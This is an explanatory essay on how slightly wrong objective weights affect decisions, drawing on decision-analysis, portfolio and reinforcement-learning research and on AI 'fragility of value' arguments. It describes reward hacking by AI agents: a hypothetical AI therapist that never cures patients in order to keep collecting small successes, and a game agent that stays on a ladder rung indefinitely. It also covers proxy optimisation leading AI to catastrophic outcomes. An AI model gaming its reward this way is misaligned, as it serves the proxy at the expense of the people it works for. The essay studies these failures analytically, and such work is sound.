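Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but choose them for her health. An AI system that learns what people want from their choices can mistake the second case for the first, and so treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that even slightly conflating means and ends can lead to the worst attainable outcome.

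An agent in the theorem's example moves between three states. It earns nothing in the common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay as long as it likes. When it leaves, it moves to the terminal goal, earns M points, and then has to return to the common state. People want the agent to earn as many points per step as possible.

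If ε is 0.01 and M is 4,000, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 3,999 points, or 39.2 per step. The worst policy, staying at the instrumental goal forever, earns −1 per step.

A state's reward is the points it earns immediately. Its value, in the language of reinforcement learning, adds up how far present and future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average. Now suppose the agent's objective gives a share β to value and the rest to reward:

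proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value.

The instrumental goal has a low reward, but its value is high because the terminal goal is only one step away. Its value exceeds that of the common state by about 3,921 points. With β at 0.05 and the common state counted as zero, the agent gets 195 proxy points per step by staying at the instrumental goal but only 41 by making round trips. It therefore stays at the instrumental goal, and its true score is −1.

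By the theorem, this happens whenever β is at least some positive number β\*, provided that ε is small enough and M large enough. The proof uses ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*². For β\* = 0.05, these conditions are ε < 0.017 and M > 3,600, which the numbers in the example meet.

The ceiling still applies here. The reward in each state acts as a weight, and the share of time the agent spends there acts as a score. Relative to the common state, the mixture raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 195. This error is almost five times the gap between the best and worst policies, which is 40.2 points per step. The ceiling is about 194 points per step, well above the actual loss of 40.2.

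A much smaller error would not have changed the agent's behaviour. The agent prefers the worst policy to the best only if it misjudges the difference between them by at least the full 40.2 points. With these values of ε and M, that happens once β exceeds about 0.0104. At a β of 0.01, the agent still makes its round trips and loses nothing. The theorem shows that for any β above zero, some environment makes the mixture disastrous. In any given environment of this kind, though, a small enough β does no harm.

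The error looks small because the proxy reward is 195 for the instrumental goal and 4,000 for the terminal goal. But the agent can spend all its time at the instrumental goal and at most about 1 per cent of it at the terminal goal, so it can get up to 195 from the first and only 39 from the second. The foundation's weight on trees was misleading for the same reason.

The long horizon makes the value large, because value adds up rewards over many steps. The agent's performance is an average per step, so even a small share of the value can exceed the most the agent could earn per step. If ε were ten times smaller and M ten times larger, the agent would wait ten times as long for a prize ten times as big, so the best policy would still earn about 40 points per step. But the β needed to trap the agent would fall from about 0.01 to about 0.001.

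According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an environment is sensitive to this mistake if it contains both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and states with high value but well below average reward that it can visit often. The paper's hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that learns to count briefly resisting a compulsion as a success. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist could get more of these small successes by never curing anyone.

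The same trap appeared in a video game experiment that the paper cites, in which an agent learned its reward function for *Montezuma's Revenge* partly from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key that completes the level. The learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example. The paper leaves a more general result to future work and describes its exact definition of the mixture as probably too strict for real systems.

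The error may not be slight in practice either. A common way to learn rewards assumes that people compare two courses of action only by the rewards they see along the way. If people also consider what is likely to happen afterward, and each comparison covers a single step, the paper proves that the system learns the value instead of the reward. This corresponds to a β of 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer comparisons, the system learns a mixture of reward and value.

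A designer can reward progress towards a goal without creating this trap. The paper cites a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adds bonuses without changing which policies are best. In essence, the agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it when it moves away, so it gains nothing by standing still.

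## What have studies of wrong weights found?

In the 1970s, psychologists reported that formulas with random weights could predict grades and diagnoses at least as well as human judges. Some concluded that choosing weights carefully was hardly worth the effort. Decision analysts replied with figures showing that careless weights could lead someone to choose a much worse car or budget. Both sides were largely right, because the value lost to a wrong weight depends on the available options.

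### The case for ignoring weights

A university can predict how well applicants will do by adding up their test scores, earlier grades and other measurements, giving each a weight. Regression, the standard statistical method, finds the weights that best fit past records. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reprints a comparison that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

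| What the formula predicts | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

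To make the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan drew each weight's size by chance and fixed only its sign, so that every measurement counted in the right direction. They did this 10,000 times for each task. They first put all the measurements on a common scale. Without this step, Dawes says, random or equal weights would be nonsensical. He concludes that one must "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

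The table supports this better for some tasks than for others. Squaring a formula's correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. For diagnoses, equal weights explain 12 per cent of the variation and the best weights explain 21 per cent, so using equal weights loses nearly half of what a formula could explain, whereas for the ellipses it loses almost nothing.

The best weights also have an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them knowing the outcomes. When they fitted weights to one part of the data and tested them on another, regression scored 0.57 on the Illinois grades and 0.38 on the Oregon ratings, both lower than equal weights scored. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. Regression kept its lead only for the diagnoses, where there were records of 861 patients.

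*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind* (Wainer, 1976) gives a mathematical reason for these results. When all variables are on a standard scale, multiplying a measurement by the wrong coefficient increases the unexplained variation by the square of the error in the coefficient. If the right coefficient is 0.9, any value from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1 per cent of the total variation. The loss is second-order, as in the city's budget, because regression minimises squared prediction error, which changes little near its minimum.

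Wainer calculates that when several uncorrelated measurements have true coefficients spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, using 0.5 for all of them loses less than 1/96 of the variation per measurement on average. The proof mistakenly adds up the squared errors over an interval half a unit wide without dividing by the width, so the figure should be 1/48, or about 2.1 per cent. Each measurement explains about 27 per cent of the variation on average, so equal weights lose roughly a thirteenth of what the right ones would explain. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that Laughlin found errors in Wainer's estimate in 1978, but they still consider the conclusion tenable.

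The name "flat maximum" for this insensitivity comes from a 1973 technical report by von Winterfeldt and Edwards. Some modellers considered it a curse because it keeps data from showing which of two models is better. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is also useful, because it lets people choose the model that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

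### Choosing is not the same as predicting

Wainer requires the measurements to be positively correlated, so that someone who does well on one tends to do well on the others. Test scores and grades meet this condition across all applicants to a university. But an admissions committee needs weights only for applicants with high scores and low grades, or the reverse, because it would prefer an applicant who is strong on both to one who is weak on both whatever the weights. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) argues that nearly all real choices involve this kind of trade-off, because options that are worse on everything are dropped before anyone has to weigh them.

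Among the options that remain, a gain on one attribute means a sacrifice on another, so the correlations tend to be negative. This changes how closely two sets of weights agree. If the true weights on two attributes are 0.75 and 0.25, the correlation between the true totals and the totals under equal weights is as follows:

| Correlation between the two attributes | Agreement between true and equal-weight totals |
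|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0 |

In the last row, an option that scores higher on one attribute scores lower on the other by the same amount, so equal weights give every option the same total and can't rank them.

A fixed budget automatically produces negative correlations. McClelland cites a Massachusetts school board that considered six ways of dividing its money among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The correlations between pairs of subjects averaged −0.33, the lowest possible average for four attributes. With eight attributes the limit is −0.14, so each correlation is weaker, but there are more of them.

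Seaver showed the effect in an unpublished 1973 simulation, which Stillwell and Edwards report. He compared sets of weights on 1,000 options with five attributes, and then on the 100 options that no other option beat on every attribute. The true weights were in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. When he used equal weights, the correlation between the resulting totals and the true totals fell from 0.75 for all the options to 0.51 for the 100. When he used weights in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are much too even but in the right order, the correlation fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

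### From disagreement to lost value

The correlation between the two sets of totals doesn't show how large the loss is, however. Suppose the linear city has true weights of 0.51 and 0.49 but uses equal weights. Its totals no longer agree with the true ones at all, yet it loses at most 3.9 per cent however it spends the money. Stillwell and Edwards found a larger loss with a high correlation. They made up eight cars with random scores from 0 to 100 on four attributes. Four remain once the cars that another car beats outright are removed. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7. Equal weights select a car whose true score is 65.1, a loss of 17.3 per cent, though the correlation between the totals is 0.90.

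McClelland therefore measures the true value of the chosen option as a share of the best attainable. The calculation uses frontiers of the form x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, where both scores run from 0 to 1. If a is 1, the frontier is a straight line. If a is 2, it is a quarter of a circle, and if a is 8, it is nearly a square, with an option that scores 0.92 on both attributes. For true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the losses are:

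| Frontier | Weights of 0.70 and 0.30 | Equal weights | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight (a = 1.1) | under 0.01% | 29% | 67% |
| Quarter circle (a = 2) | 0.3% | 11% | 40% |
| Nearly square (a = 8) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The 1970s dispute was about equal weights, shown in the middle column. Equal weights are a large error when one attribute counts three times as much as the other, and they can lose a lot of value when options trade off sharply. A slight error, shown in the first column, loses very little on any of the three frontiers.

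On a nearly straight frontier, the weights mainly have to be in the right order. McClelland calculates that if a is 1.1, putting all the weight on the more important attribute loses less than 10 per cent of the value whatever the true weights are, and does better than equal weights unless the true weights are between 0.47 and 0.53. On the quarter circle, neither putting all the weight on one attribute nor using equal weights is reliable, but the weights still don't have to be very accurate. If the true weight is 0.25, any weight from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95 per cent of the value.

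Real data gave a similar result. Newman compared equal weights with those the Automobile Club of Southern California had set for 11 attributes of cars. Of 24 cars, the one ranked first by the club's weights was worth 68 points and the one ranked first by equal weights was worth 59, a loss of 13 per cent. Weights based only on the attributes' order of importance ranked the same car first as the club's weights did, so no value was lost.

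### The Denver bullets

Both sides in the dispute used the same case as evidence. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, while the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen with equal weights stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously. The city council adopted it.

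For Dawes, this was a success for equal weights. McClelland found that only three of the 80 bullets could win under any weights. With each attribute scaled from 0 to 1, they were:

| True weight on stopping power | Best bullet's stopping score | Best bullet's score for avoiding injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. If the true weight on stopping power were 0.7, that bullet would be worth 0.45 and the best one 0.7, so choosing the middle bullet would lose 35 per cent of the value.

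The two assessments concern different questions. The new bullet was better than the old one on both counts, so the city gained, whatever the right weights were. Whether it could have gained much more depends on weights that the policymakers never settled. As in the linear city, a slight error in the weights could change the outcome a lot but lose little value. If the true weight were 0.55 and the city used 0.53, it would choose a bullet with a stopping score of 0.28 instead of 1, but lose only 1.6 per cent of the value.

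### Failing to adjust for the range

These results are reassuring only when the errors in people's weights are small. The errors can be large when an attribute's achievable range changes, because people often fail to adjust its weight.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked psychology students to weigh six attributes of apartments and six attributes of possible sites for a natural gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins a year, and asked for new weights. They told the students to take the ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, which gave 40 revised weights. Of these revisions, 48 per cent went in the right direction, about as many as guessing would produce, and only one was correct.

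The students' mistakes in revising the weights changed the decision in only 3 of the 40 cases. The required changes were small, though, typically less than 20 per cent of the weight. The researchers thought this might also explain why the students missed them, so they ran a second experiment with a larger change.

This one had three cars and two attributes, fuel economy and weight. Students read that fuel economy counted twice as much as the car's weight, and that someone had then found a way to double every car's mileage. This doubled the range in mileage, so the ratio should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 answered that the ratio should stay at 2:1, and five gave the correct answer. Another group of 35 got instructions that hinted strongly at a change. Thirteen of them gave unusable answers, and about two thirds of those who changed the ratio moved it in the wrong direction.

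Later researchers used a range-sensitivity index, which is 1 if people adjust a weight fully and 0 if they don't adjust it. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results. Von Nitzsch and Weber found values between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found almost the same. In Fischer's experiments, the index was 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity in five of six experiments. Subjects did adjust in the sixth, which used scales the experimenters had invented so that nobody could have an opinion about them beforehand.

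Monat made up an example to show when this matters. A buyer cares mostly about price and gives it a weight of 0.7, with 0.1 each for fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on offer cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Scores run from 0 for the worst of the three to 10 for the best, so the cheapest car gets all 10 points for price although it costs only $200 less than the most expensive. The correct weight on price for such a narrow range is 0.18. With that weight, the most expensive car, which is the best on everything else, scores 8.2 and the cheapest scores 1.8.

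A buyer who keeps the weight of 0.7 chooses the cheapest car and loses 78 per cent of the attainable value, counting a car that is worst on everything as zero. Even a buyer with an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's experiment with swing weights, would give price a weight of 0.51 and choose the cheapest car by 5.1 points to 4.9. The example is extreme because the heaviest weight is on the attribute that varies least, and the weight error is large when the weights are compared on the right scale. But the buyer is right about how much money matters and may not notice the error.

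### Portfolios that change a lot and lose little

Investors face a related problem when they divide their money between assets. In the standard model, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor wants a high expected return and low risk, measured by variance. The portfolio's expected return is the sum of each asset's expected return multiplied by its share of the money. Expected returns therefore play the role of value weights, and an error in one shifts money towards the overrated asset in the same way. Each further dollar in the same asset adds more risk than the last, so investing in it has diminishing returns.

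Suppose two stocks each have an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns vary, of 20 per cent, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. An investor calculates her risk-adjusted return by subtracting 1.5 times the variance from the expected return. The portfolio with the highest risk-adjusted return is half of each stock. If she overestimates the first stock's return by half a percentage point, she puts 92 per cent of her money into it, but her risk-adjusted return falls by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

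The shift is large because the stocks are close substitutes. If their correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would move her only to 54 per cent and lose her about 0.01 points. Both the shift and the loss are ten times as large at the original correlation, because true value falls only a tenth as steeply when the portfolio moves away from the best one.

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, studied this with larger portfolios. They found that when investors could not sell borrowed assets, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return drove half the others out of the portfolio but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return and standard deviation. When investors could sell borrowed assets and put the proceeds into whatever looked best, the portfolio could change much more, and its return and risk could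 also be extremely sensitive to changes in assets' expected returns.

Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, added random errors to the estimates for ten large American stocks and calculated how much guaranteed return an investor would give up by holding the resulting portfolio instead of the best one. At a moderate tolerance for risk, errors in expected returns lost the investor roughly ten times as much as errors of the same relative size in variances. The gap was wider for investors who minded risk less. The risk term is weaker for them, so errors move their portfolios further, much as the city's budget moves further when returns diminish weakly.

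The comparison with value weights has limits. An investor can eventually check expected returns against actual ones, though stock returns vary so much that this takes many years of data. A city has no similar way to learn that it gives parks too much weight. Expected returns also don't have to add up to 1. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves a fully invested portfolio unchanged, whereas weights can all be multiplied by the same number without changing the decision. An error in the variances changes the curvature of the investor's objective, so it corresponds to a mistake about diminishing returns rather than a weight error.

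### Reinforcement learning and the angle between rewards

In reinforcement learning, the rewards again act as weights, and the score for each reward is how often the system collects it. The score combinations the system can reach form a polytope, so the best behaviour can jump from one corner to another as the rewards change.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) uses this picture to explain why training on a faulty reward, or proxy, often helps at first and then does harm. It treats the true reward and the proxy as arrows and measures the error by the angle between them. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, improving the proxy also improves the true reward until the system reaches a side of the polytope. The system then has to turn and continue along that side, which may still improve the proxy while making the true reward worse.

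The linear city behaves the same way if it builds up its spending step by step. Suppose the true weights are 0.51 for clinics and 0.49 for parks, and the city reverses them. It first raises spending on both services in proportion to its weights, until it runs out of money with 49 spent on clinics and 51 on parks. The true total is then 49.98. Moving money from clinics to parks still raises the total under the city's weights, so the city does this until parks have all 100, and the true total falls to 49. If the true weights were 0.6 and 0.4 and the city reversed them, the true total would rise to 48 and then fall to 40.

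The two arrows are about 2 degrees apart in the first case and about 23 degrees apart in the second. The angle limits how much harm the last stretch can do in a given situation, but whether it does any depends on how the sides of the polytope are placed. McClelland's quarter circle has no flat sides, and the share of value that remains is the cosine of the angle, so an error of 2 degrees loses less than 0.1 per cent.

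Pan and colleagues studied the effect of the optimiser's ability by giving agents of different sizes different amounts of training on the same faulty rewards, some of which were misweighted. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once agents passed a certain level of ability. In the city's case, a weak optimiser would have stopped where the money ran out, and the weights would have looked harmless. But several of the faulty rewards measured the wrong attribute or covered too little of the situation, so the overall pattern cannot be attributed to wrong weights.

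### Weights learned from forced choices

The most direct measurement of the value lost to wrong weights comes from a simulation by Flanigan and Si, who study people with several priorities. Systems that learn what people want, including language models, usually ask them to choose between two options. When someone is torn or indifferent, a forced choice may reflect something other than her weights. Flanigan and Si examined how far off the learned weights would be and how the errors would affect decisions.

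In each simulated decision, a program selected one of five candidates, such as patients who need a transplant. Each candidate had five features, scored at random between 0 and 1, and the true objective was a weighted sum of the features. The program learned the weights by asking a simulated person to choose between pairs of candidates. It assumed she always answered according to her weights, with some random noise, but when she was undecided, she either flipped a coin, followed the most important priority that favoured one of the two, or chose the candidate more like herself. The researchers repeated the test for 40 sets of true weights.

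| How the person decides when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| The candidate more like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is measured as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates in a decision. The worst-case loss is measured on the set of candidates where the learned weights lose the most value, as a share of the largest such gap that any set could have.

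The weight errors behind these losses were not small. The absolute errors in the five weights added up to between 0.28 and 0.48, or 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum of 2. Since no feature score can shift by more than 1, the loss in any single decision can be at most 28 to 48 per cent of the largest possible gap. The worst losses found were not far below this limit, so it is a fairly good guide to the worst case. It is a poor guide to the average loss, which was between 15 and 40 times smaller than the worst.

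The kind of error mattered as well as its size. A person who favoured candidates like herself pushed the learned weights towards her own features in 35 of the 40 runs, which caused the largest losses on both measures. A person who followed her top priority led the program to give that priority too much weight in 38 runs, by 0.13 on average. Following the top priority was worse on average than flipping a coin but better in the worst case, because the program's mistakes still favoured something she cared about a lot. Flanigan and Si also found that the average loss closely followed the angle between the true and the learned weights.

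The averages are low partly because the researchers drew each candidate's features independently, so a candidate who was strong on one feature was no more likely to be weak on another. Real shortlists often contain only candidates whose strengths come with weaknesses elsewhere, and the same learned weights would probably lead to bad choices more often on those lists.

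## Do these results show that human values are fragile?

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values steers it. Value has several dimensions, he wrote, and the loss of just one could be enough: "A single blow and all value shatters." The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes this passage, thinks readers easily take away a broader lesson, that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong objective tends to end somewhere worthless or horrible. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

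1. An AI's values differ slightly from ours.
2. The AI optimises hard for its own values.
3. Hard optimisation leads to extreme outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are worth little to us.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, says it worries less about bad people building a self-improving AI than about nobody knowing how to give such an AI known, stable preferences.

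The results so far count against the last step if the slight difference is a slightly wrong weight. Whether they count against it in general depends on what other kinds of slight difference are possible.

### What Yudkowsky's examples change

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that shares all our values except boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. An AI that lacked only a concern for contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life. One that lacked only a concern for consciousness might create beings that seem to flourish but feel nothing. In all three examples, the AI lacks a value altogether. Carlsmith cites an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that these are rather specific ways for an AI's values to be slightly different from ours.

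Boredom is a special case, because it resembles diminishing returns. If the thousandth replay of an experience is worth less than the first, an AI that values every replay equally is like the linear optimiser that closed all the parks. In one version of the example, aliens do get bored, but much less easily than we do. In the city, an optimiser that set the curvature at half its true value lost 1.9 per cent, while one that set it at a tenth lost 62 per cent. A much weaker tendency to boredom could therefore do great damage, but this would be a large error about returns rather than about weights.

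Yudkowsky sometimes makes a more general claim, that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting world would fall off rapidly. Another version compares values to a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. This is a reasonable picture of a mistake about what to measure, since a changed byte might turn "happiness" into something else entirely. It fits a mistake about weights poorly, because a city that uses a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.60 gets almost the same clinics and parks.

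### Does harder optimisation make a small error worse?

Carlsmith says "extremal Goodhart" is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. The true objective and a slightly wrong one mostly agree on familiar options, but a powerful AI searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong objective is no better, by the true objective, than one chosen at random. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split toward opposite ends of the map.

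Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, and says that someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. With a weight error, the correlation holds in one simple case. Suppose many options have independent, normally distributed scores on two attributes, the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the AI uses 0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between the true totals and the AI's totals is 0.98. If the AI picks the option with its highest total, that option has on average 98 per cent of the advantage over an average option that the best option by the true weights has. Searching a billion options instead of a thousand finds better options by both sets of weights but doesn't change this percentage.

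This result fits a common reply to the fragility argument, based on the 2ε bound, that the danger comes from objectives that fail to generalise rather than from approximate ones. A wrong weight generalises well because it multiplies the same scores in strange situations as in familiar ones. But a value function fitted to ordinary amounts of spending, or a description of happiness based on ordinary people, may not generalise to unusual cases.

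Another reply is that whether small errors are ruinous depends on how their size is measured. An AI may represent the world so differently from us that two objectives that are close together in its representation are far apart in ours. The foundation that planted trees instead of saving lives had a simple version of this problem, because its error was only 0.00099 in absolute terms but meant overvaluing trees by a factor of 100. Values could well be robust to small percentage errors in the value weights but fragile to small changes in a neural network.

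Fragility also depends on how an AI's motives shape the future. On this view, it measures how much a particular change to the motives of a particular kind of AI worsens the outcome. The same flaw might be ruinous in an AI that nobody can stop but do little harm in one that people can correct as they go. So two people who agree about human values can disagree about fragility because they have different AIs in mind.

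If any difference in values were ruinous, people would have as much to fear from each other as from an AI. Carlsmith points out that the extremal Goodhart argument sets no limit on how small a difference can be ruinous, so it might imply that most humans are "paperclippers" relative to one another. (A paperclipper is an agent whose ideal world, full of paperclips, is worthless to everyone else.) People might avoid this problem if they came to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that hypothesis convenient and undefended. Whether people would agree is also a separate question from whether small differences in final values do harm.

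His own example compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about minimizing suffering. Given unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would seek bliss, while the negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. But negative utilitarians give happiness no weight. Two classical utilitarians who differed by 10 per cent on how much suffering counts would both choose a world of bliss without suffering, if they could have it.

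Some values are not fragile even when the AI's values are very different. A paperclip maximiser would satisfy someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist, and someone who cares only about preventing suffering can accept a universe of lifeless objects. It might also be enough for an AI to care a little about what humans want. If its objective were logarithmic in resources and gave human values a weight of 1 per cent, it would devote 1 per cent of all resources to them, which could be plenty if they need few. With the same weight in a linear objective, it would probably devote nothing to them.

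### When the objective leaves a value out

Neth examines the best-developed model of a missing value, which comes from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. Raising any feature uses resources, and each feature has a minimum level. True value rises with every feature, but the AI maximises a proxy that includes only some of them.

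Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature left out of the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could lower it and spend the resources saved on a feature in the proxy.

To get from there to a disaster, they assume that if any feature keeps falling without limit, true value does too, however the available resources are used. It follows that optimising the proxy will push true value below any given level if the floor of some feature the proxy omits is low enough. Neth objects that floors may not be that low, in which case they limit the damage, and that the assumption excludes every true objective with a limit to how bad things can get. Adding such a limit, however, changes neither the AI's choice nor the fact that a better choice was available.

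He proposes a different condition, Minimal Balance, under which every best attainable state has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. If the condition holds, the AI's choice cannot be the best one. Minimal Balance seems plausible for the world as a whole, but it can fail. In the linear city with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best outcome gives parks nothing, so an optimiser whose objective left out parks would lose no value. The condition also doesn't determine how large the loss is when there is one.

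None of this applies directly to weights. Neth mentions that someone who doesn't know the weights might simply add the features up, and says that this is a different kind of proxy from one that leaves features out. His example with two goods, where each further unit takes twice as many resources as the last, shows how different the two are. True value is the plain sum of happiness and beauty, so the correct weights are equal:

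| AI's weights on happiness and beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 0.9% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 36% |
| 1 and 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 36% |

The AI ignores beauty entirely only if its weight on beauty is a tenth of the correct figure or less. At higher weights, some beauty remains because the first units take few resources to produce.

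### Objectives that keep every value

An AI can also care about everything we care about and still go wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a guarantee that an AI's values resemble ours would rule out a disaster. They call an AI's values catastrophic if optimising them with ever greater power drives true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation. Values are η-catastrophic if true value ends up at η or below.

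Their simplest world has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the AI disagrees with us about at most a fraction β of them. If we consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can meet this guarantee whenever β permits even one disagreement, because the AI need only assign the worst state a value of 1. If we consider some states perfect, the AI's values are catastrophic only if it also misjudges all of those, so a looser guarantee is enough to rule them out.

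They illustrate this with an AI that sets two railway switches:

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four states but still causes a crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and one wrong value would still be enough to cause a crash.

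But this is not a weight error, because changing the weights to match the AI's column would mean reversing the sign of one of them. The human column fits a weighted sum in which turning train 1 subtracts 0.5, turning train 2 subtracts 0.2, and a crash subtracts a further 0.2. To get the AI's column, a crash would have to add 0.8.

Cross and colleagues consider a world where states vary continuously, and assume that training guarantees the AI's values rarely differ from ours by more than a small tolerance. They prove that some catastrophic values always meet this guarantee, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The proof adds a thin spike to the true objective at the worst state. Sampling would seldom reveal the spike, but a powerful optimiser would find it. This result doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, which requires the two objectives to be close in every state. A weight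 error cannot produce such a spike, because it changes the value of similar outcomes by similar amounts. Cross and colleagues say that the spike is not very natural, and that they have proved only that catastrophic values exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

Their last model is the closest to the case of wrong weights. The AI cares about all the attributes we care about and always prefers more of each, but it may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues call its objective a tradeoff proxy. They prove that, if the attributes can't grow without limit, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some outcome on the trade-off frontier is worth η or less to us. A restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore end up serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

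The theorem does not limit how wrong a proxy's trade-offs can be. In the city where each service receives between 10 and 90, the worst outcome on the frontier gives clinics 10 and parks 90. It is worth 40 points, while the best is worth 74. The theorem guarantees that some tradeoff proxy selects this outcome, but an optimiser with the right value functions would select it only if its weight for clinics were 0.1 or less, when the true weight is 0.6. Other tradeoff proxies are not weighted sums, so their errors are in how they combine the attributes.

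Cross and colleagues give one example in which only the weights differ: humans value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b. If a and b share a fixed total, the AI loses half the attainable value by choosing only b. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle, it loses 20 per cent. But this AI has the weights backwards. With a smaller error, such as valuing 1.9a + 1.1b, it would lose nothing on the straight frontier and 0.2 per cent on the circle.

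Even unlimited errors in the trade-offs can drive true value to its minimum only if the set of options is odd. The set must contain an option that, compared with every other option, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus with such points at two opposite corners, and concede that it isn't a very natural shape.

### A narrow target

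Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach a conclusion that sounds much like fragility in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They argue that few futures would be "mostly great" if nobody made a serious effort to bring about the best one, even if everybody were rich, free and happy. A "mostly great" future is one that scores above 0.5 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1.

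They list many flaws that could lose most of the value without anyone noticing. Only some involve weights:

| Flaw in the future | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Society accepts too much suffering for the sake of freedom | Weight error, perhaps a large one |
| People discount later years when they shouldn't | Weight error that grows with time |
| Society bans the most valuable goods | Leaving a value out |
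| Machines feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, which also matter | Leaving a value out |
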